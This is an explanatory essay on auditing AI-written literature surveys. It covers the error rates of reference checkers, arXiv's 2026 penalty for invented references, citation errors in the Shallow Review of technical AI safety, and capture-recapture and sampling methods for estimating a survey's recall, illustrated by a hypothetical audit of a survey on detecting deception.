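Four of the tools were right in about half of their flags, but only because almost a third of the references in the test were problematic. Suppose a survey has 200 references, four of them invented, and RefChecker performs as it did in the test. It would catch all four or nearly all, but would also flag about 99 of the 196 real ones. Only 4% of its flags would be right, and a reader who trusted them all would conclude that about half of the references were invented.

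Many of those false alarms came from misreading references in PDF files. Checkers raise fewer of them when given a clean list of references with identifiers. In Tay's test, which used such a list, the checker wrongly flagged only seven out of 100. Three of those seven had no DOI, so the checker had to rely on their titles.

In a survey of AI safety, the tools would also flag real forum posts that are missing from their databases and some preprints whose titles have changed. A survey that cites more grey literature would then appear to contain more invented references, and an evaluator comparing two surveys could penalise the one with better coverage.

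Checkers also miss errors. A link test passes any reference whose link opens, even if the page has nothing to do with the title. A title search passes a real title even if the link is wrong or the authors are made up. A reference that gives the title of a real heart study but links to an orthodontics paper would pass both tests if they were run separately. To catch the mismatch, the program has to open the link and compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.

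Language models are not a dependable substitute. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search turned on, and asked which were valid. The average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. ERNIE, the most accurate at 56%, caught every invalid reference but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better, but an evaluator should test any model on references already known to be valid or invalid before relying on it.

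A person therefore has to confirm every flag before the evaluator calls a reference invented. In an audit of computing education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of 464 candidates, using deliberately strict criteria. Xu and colleagues needed 16 assistants and about a month to review 2,530 flagged references. A single survey might produce a few dozen flags, which one person could check in a day or two.

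The evaluator also needs to check a sample of the references that the checker passed, and a large audit needs a large sample. Xu and colleagues found no errors in 400 of the references that their program had accepted, but the error rate could still be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, the 2.2 million references would include about 16,000 missed errors, more than 20 times as many as they confirmed. For a survey with 120 references, the evaluator can avoid this problem by checking every reference by hand.

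### arXiv's penalty for invented references

Mislabelling a real reference as invented can now harm the people who post a survey. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors could face a one-year ban for submitting work with clear signs of unchecked language-model output, as Research Information reported. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", and it can include invented references or comments the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

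CERN Courier (2026) gives further details from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may then require their next few papers, typically three, to have passed peer review. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson describes the penalty as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

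Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives some support to this doubt, estimating that 79% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past the moderators before the ban. A false alarm should not lead to a suspension if arXiv keeps to its own standard of incontrovertible evidence, because a forum post's absence from an index does not meet that standard.

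Many AI-written surveys of AI safety could not appear on arXiv because its computer science section stopped accepting unpublished review papers, citing the amount of machine-written text among them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that such text was more common in reviews than in other papers. But there were so many more of the other papers that almost six times as many of them were machine-written.

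## Auditing one survey, with numbers

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the annual overview mentioned earlier, sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. People wrote it and used language models to process the links, so it is not an AI-written survey like the earlier ones. But it contained errors of the kind an audit looks for, and a reader reported some of them publicly.

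### Errors in the Shallow Review

The team collected more than 3,000 links and had a language model filter them for relevance and assign them to agendas. The review's *Methodology* page reports "systematic omissions" at this step. The team then made the filter more cautious and manually reviewed everything it kept. They spent about two hours on each entry, had ten friends review the draft, and asked 50 safety researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

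The reader who reported errors was from AE Studio, a company whose alignment research has its own entry in the review. The entry listed three of the company's outputs. All three links led to real work, but the titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", did not belong to any paper or post. The entry also listed a critique that the reader could not find. Its web address contained "example-critique", which looks like placeholder text from a language model. By the rule in the previous section, only the critique is an invented reference. The three outputs are real works with wrong details, because their links identify them.

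The authors do not appear to have replied to this comment, but they corrected the entry. By February 2026, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* on the review's website listed the three papers the reader had supplied and no critique. Another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing. One of the authors answered that the team had written the review entirely themselves, and linked to an account of how they had used language models. Those uses included extracting details such as titles from the links and formatting the final text. Either step could have introduced an invented title, even if people wrote every sentence.

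The review also contains errors that the comments under it do not mention. In February 2026, the website's page on *Synthetic data for alignment* listed eight outputs, six of them unrelated to the subject. One was about quantum gates and another about stochastic equations. The forum version has AI papers in those six places, but credits them to the unrelated papers' authors. For example, it names Said Boulite, who worked on the stochastic equations, as the lead author of *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). That paper is about training a model with prompts that request bad behaviour so that it learns less of that behaviour. Elsewhere, the review credits the paper correctly. Wrong arXiv identifiers would explain the errors in both versions if a program used them to look up titles for the website and authors for the forum.

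Three wrong titles in 800 links is 0.4%, but this counts only reported errors. The reader checked the entry about their own company, and nobody has reported checking the rest. Adding the six errors on synthetic data brings the count to nine, or 1.1%, which is still a minimum. In the two affected entries, nine of the 11 outputs were wrong, but that is weak evidence about the other entries because the errors are clustered. The total of 800 is also uncertain. The authors give it as about 700 in one place and about 800 in another, and some works appear twice in the same list.

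Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of links from the whole review. If two of 100 sampled links had errors, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7%. Checking ten complete entries would give a less reliable estimate, since one bad entry could account for most of the errors. An evaluator who finds an error should also check the rest of that entry, but exclude any further errors found this way from the rate.

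Readers can check a survey's links, but the links don't show which works the survey omits. Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper is not strong evidence that the paper is irrelevant. To measure how much a survey omits, an evaluator has to estimate how many relevant works exist.

### Estimating how many works nobody found

The rest of this section follows a hypothetical audit, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named. A language model has written a survey with 100 references on the question "Which methods detect deception by language models, and how well do they work?" The model last searched for papers on 30 June 2026. Two people who have not seen the survey search separately for relevant works that were public by that date. Both search databases, arXiv, the forums and company websites. One finds 120 works (list A) and the other finds 90 (list B). The lists share 45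 works, so together they contain 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different works.

Capture-recapture uses the overlap to estimate how many works both people missed. List A contains 45 of the 90 works on list B, or half. If the two searches were independent, list A should also contain about half of all relevant works. It has 120, so the total should be about 240:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 90 / 45 = 240

n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of works on both. About 75 works would then be missing from both lists. *No one data source captures all* uses the same formula to estimate how many maternal deaths in an Indonesian province went unrecorded. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) applies the formula to the bibliographies of literature reviews and proposes using it to decide when to stop searching. Chao's estimator, which Bron and colleagues used as a stopping rule,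 extends the idea to more than two lists.

With small overlaps, a few shared works more or less can change the estimate a lot. A common correction is Chapman's formula, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses to estimate unreported infections:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives an estimate of 238 for the two lists, with a 95% confidence interval of about 200 to 276. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which works out the mathematics for two authors searching for studies for the same survey, argues that Chapman's formula does not strictly apply when both try to find every study.

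A more serious problem is the assumption that every work is equally easy to find. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that the estimate can be biased in either direction when this is false. In a literature search it is nearly always false, because well-cited papers turn up in every database and reference list. Suppose that 420 relevant works really exist, and that both people find most of the well-cited ones but few of the others:

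| | Works that exist | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well cited | 60 | 48 | 45 | 36 | 60 |
| Little cited | 360 | 72 | 45 | 9 | 360 |
| All works | 420 | 120 | 90 | 45 | 240 |

The lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, so the formula still gives 240, although the true total is 420. Most of the overlap comes from well-cited papers that are easy to find, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* warns of the same problem with any group of papers that is much harder to find than the rest.

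The error inflates the estimate of recall. If 90 of the survey's 100 references are relevant, its recall appears to be 90 out of 240, or 38%, but is really 90 out of 420, or 21%.

Estimating the two groups separately gives the right total here because the searches were independent within each group. An evaluator could group works by source type and by citation count relative to works from the same month. But the estimate for little-cited works is based on only nine shared works, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 170 to 500. The evaluator also can't know whether some works within a group are still harder to find than others.

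Estimates from different lists can agree and still be wrong. Of the survey's 90 relevant references, 66 are among the 165 works that the two people found. Treating the survey as another search gives an estimate of 165 × 90 / 66 = 225, close to the earlier 240. Both estimates are far too low because the survey, like the two people's searches, favours well-cited papers. The earlier estimate would instead have been much too high if one person had searched only journals and the other only forums, because their lists would have shared very few works.

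Estimates for real reviews also depend on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two models to a review on preventing blocked bile-duct stents. One model estimated that 82 articles were missing (95% confidence interval 52 to 128), and the other estimated 127 (86 to 186). For a review on sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 and 188. Readers could have learned from either model that articles were missing, but neither gives an estimate reliable enough for calculating recall.

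### Relative recall and sampling the remainder

To measure relative recall, the evaluator takes works that other people have found and calculates what share of them the survey cites. This does not require an estimate of the total number of relevant works. Recall on any benchmark list is relative in this sense. In the hypothetical audit, the survey cites 66 of the 165 works on the combined list, so its relative recall is 40%.

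Medical librarians use the method to test search queries. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes a team that tested queries for studies on diagnosing deep vein thrombosis against the studies included in 16 published reviews. Those studies came from a wider range of journals and years than the team could have read through by hand. The same paper notes that the result may be too high if the reviews themselves missed studies. Few published reviews evaluate their search queries or report doing so, according to a survey of reviews in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

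A team can also overfit its search to its test articles. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, reviewers chose 30 articles they considered important and adjusted their search terms to retrieve them. The final search found 29, which they reported as 96.7% comprehensiveness. Even if they had not adjusted the terms, the 95% confidence interval would run from 83% to almost 100% because they tested only 30 articles. The search probably did worse on other relevant articles. Developers would have the same problem if they tuned a survey-writing system on a benchmark list and then reported its recall on that list.

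The most direct way to look for omissions is to read some of the works that the survey left out. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the general method. The evaluator draws random samples of the documents that a search kept and those that it rejected, and uses them to estimate the number of relevant documents in each group:

Recall = relevant works kept / (relevant works kept + relevant works left out)

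Suppose a broad search in the hypothetical audit also returns 4,900 works that are neither cited in the survey nor on the combined list. The experts read a random sample of 300 and find 14 relevant ones, or 4.7%. At that rate, about 229 of the 4,900 works are relevant. Another 99 works (165 − 66) are on the combined list but not in the survey. The survey's recall is therefore about 90 / (90 + 99 + 229) = 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 29%.

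| Method | Relevant works, known or estimated | Survey's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Relative recall on the combined list | 165 | 40% |
| Capture-recapture | 240 | 38% |
| Sampling the remainder | 418 | 22% |

Sampling comes closest to the true total of 420 because a random draw gives an obscure paper the same chance as a famous one. It still can't count works that the broad search missed, such as a forum post that isn't in any index. For the *Shallow Review*, an outside evaluator could start from the roughly 3,300 candidate links that the team published. The review left out at least 2,500 of them, and the evaluator could sample those to estimate how many should have been included.

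With only 100 references, the survey could have cited at most 24% of 418 works, so its key-study recall matters more. Random sampling can easily miss key studies because they are rare. If none of the 300 sampled works is key, up to 1% of the remainder, or 49 works, could still be. The experts would do better to read every work in the remainder that a language model flags as a direct test of a detection method, and then sample the rest.

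### How certain the results are

Suppose the two experts have graded 40 of the 165 listed works as key, and the survey cites 36 of those 40. Its key-study recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 97%. A list with more key studies would narrow the interval. If the survey cited 95 of 100, for example, the interval would be 89% to 98%.

These intervals treat the listed studies as a random sample of all key studies. The sample isn't random, because both searchers were more likely to find well-known studies. The survey's writer probably was too, so the real recall may be lower than the intervals suggest. If the list did contain every key study on the question, there would be no sampling error, and recall would be exactly 36 out of 40.

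An evaluator who says that a survey finds more than 95% of key studies should give a confidence level, as Callaghan and colleagues ask of stopping rules. If the true recall were exactly 95%, the chance of finding all of n randomly chosen key studies would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so for 95% confidence the survey must include all 59 studies in a sample of that size. If it misses one study, the sample must have at least 93, and if it misses two, at least 124. Few questions in AI safety have 59 key studies, so most audits cannot show that a survey reached the usual 95% target. Even a perfect score on the 40 studies here would only show a recall above about 93%.

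By the same calculation, an evaluator who finds no invented references among 100 could still be looking at a survey with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 100 real references is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. To show a rate below 1%, the evaluator would need to check 299 references and find none invented.

In the hypothetical audit, the 100 references are the survey's whole bibliography, so the survey certainly contains no invented references. The 3% limit applies to the system that wrote it and to that system's future surveys. The limit may be too low, because errors can cluster, as they did in the *Shallow Review*. A hundred references from ten surveys would therefore be better evidence about the system than a hundred from one.

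### A one-page audit report

For comparison, the evaluator audits a human-written survey of the same question in the same way. The literature search for that survey ended on 31 December 2025. Neither survey's references were used to build the benchmark list. The experts grade the citations in both surveys that are not on the list and find no new key studies. They also check 100 randomly chosen claims from each survey against the cited sources, without knowing which survey a claim came from.

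Each survey's recall by source type and date covers only the key studies that were public before its writers stopped searching. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI-written survey | Human-written survey |
|---|---|---|
| Last search | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2025 |
| References | 100 | 110 |
| **Key studies cited** | | |
| Of all 40 | 36 (90%) | 26 (65%) |
| Of those public before the last search | 36 of 40 (76% to 97%) | 26 of 28 (76% to 99%) |
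| **By source type** | | |
| Papers and preprints | 27 of 28 | 20 of 20 |
| Forum posts | 5 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory reports and system cards | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| **By date first public** | | |
| To December 2025 | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| January to June 2026 | 9 of 12 | Not scored |
| **Errors in citations** | | |
| Invented references | 0 of 100 | 0 of 110 |
| Real references with wrong details | 8 of 100 | 9 of 110 |
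| Claims that the source does not support | 24 of 100 (16% to 34%) | 12 of 100 (6% to 20%) |

The report should also name each missing key study, say what it found and give the likely reason for the omission. A reader can then judge how much each omission matters, and a developer can see which step to fix. For the AI-written survey, the list might look like this, with titles in place of the descriptions:

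| Missing key study | First public | Finding | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | September 2025 | A popular detector was responding to the wording of the test questions | Not in the indexes searched |
| Forum post | March 2026 | Another detector stops working in long conversations | Not in the indexes searched |
| Preprint | May 2026 | Three detectors fail on newer models | Too new for the indexes |
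| System card | June 2026 | A detector missed most deception in a deployed product | Found by the search but not cited |

Some human reviewers already explain their omissions in this way. *Modular literature review*, which presents a method for reviews that guide health policy, ran 29 extra searches for studies it had missed. The searches returned 25 records, of which 15 were ineligible and six were already in the dataset or in the reference lists of eligible articles. The other four were probably real omissions. A screener had wrongly rejected one, two had not reported information that the screeners needed, and the reviewers could not explain the fourth. The first omission calls for better screening, whereas the two with missing information might have needed a full-text check.

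Recall on the 40 key studies is 90% for the AI-written survey and 65% for the human one, but most of that gap comes from the 12 studies that appeared after the human authors had stopped searching. Of the 28 earlier studies, the AI-written survey cites 27 and the human one 26, a difference too small to favour either. An evaluator who reported only recall on all 40 studies would miss this and conclude that the AI-written survey was much better.

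A recall of 90% also understates how much the omissions matter, because all four missing studies report that detectors fail. If the AI-written survey concludes that current methods catch most deception, these omissions may be the only reason. Any search that relied on scholarly indexes could easily have missed two of the four, and the human authors also missed the forum post from September 2025.

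The AI-written survey also has twice as many unsupported claims. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 23 points. The human-written survey is therefore probably more accurate, but the sample of claims is too small to show by how much. The two surveys have similar rates of wrong details, and neither contains an invented reference, so checking only the bibliographies would have shown almost no difference.

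Based on these results, the AI-written survey would be a good way to find recent papers on detecting deception. A reader should not rely on its conclusion until someone has added the four missing studies and checked the claims behind it. The human survey is a safer guide to what the older studies found, but it needs an update to cover 2026 and the two forum posts it omits.

These verdicts apply to two surveys of one question, and a system's result on a single review can differ widely from its average. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found this for medical databases. Searching Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together found 96% of the relevant references across a large set of reviews, but the chance of missing more than 5% in any one review was 33%. Replacing Google Scholar with Web of Science lowered that chance only to 30%. To judge the system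 that wrote the AI survey, an evaluator would need to audit its surveys of several questions and report the lowest recall as well as the average.
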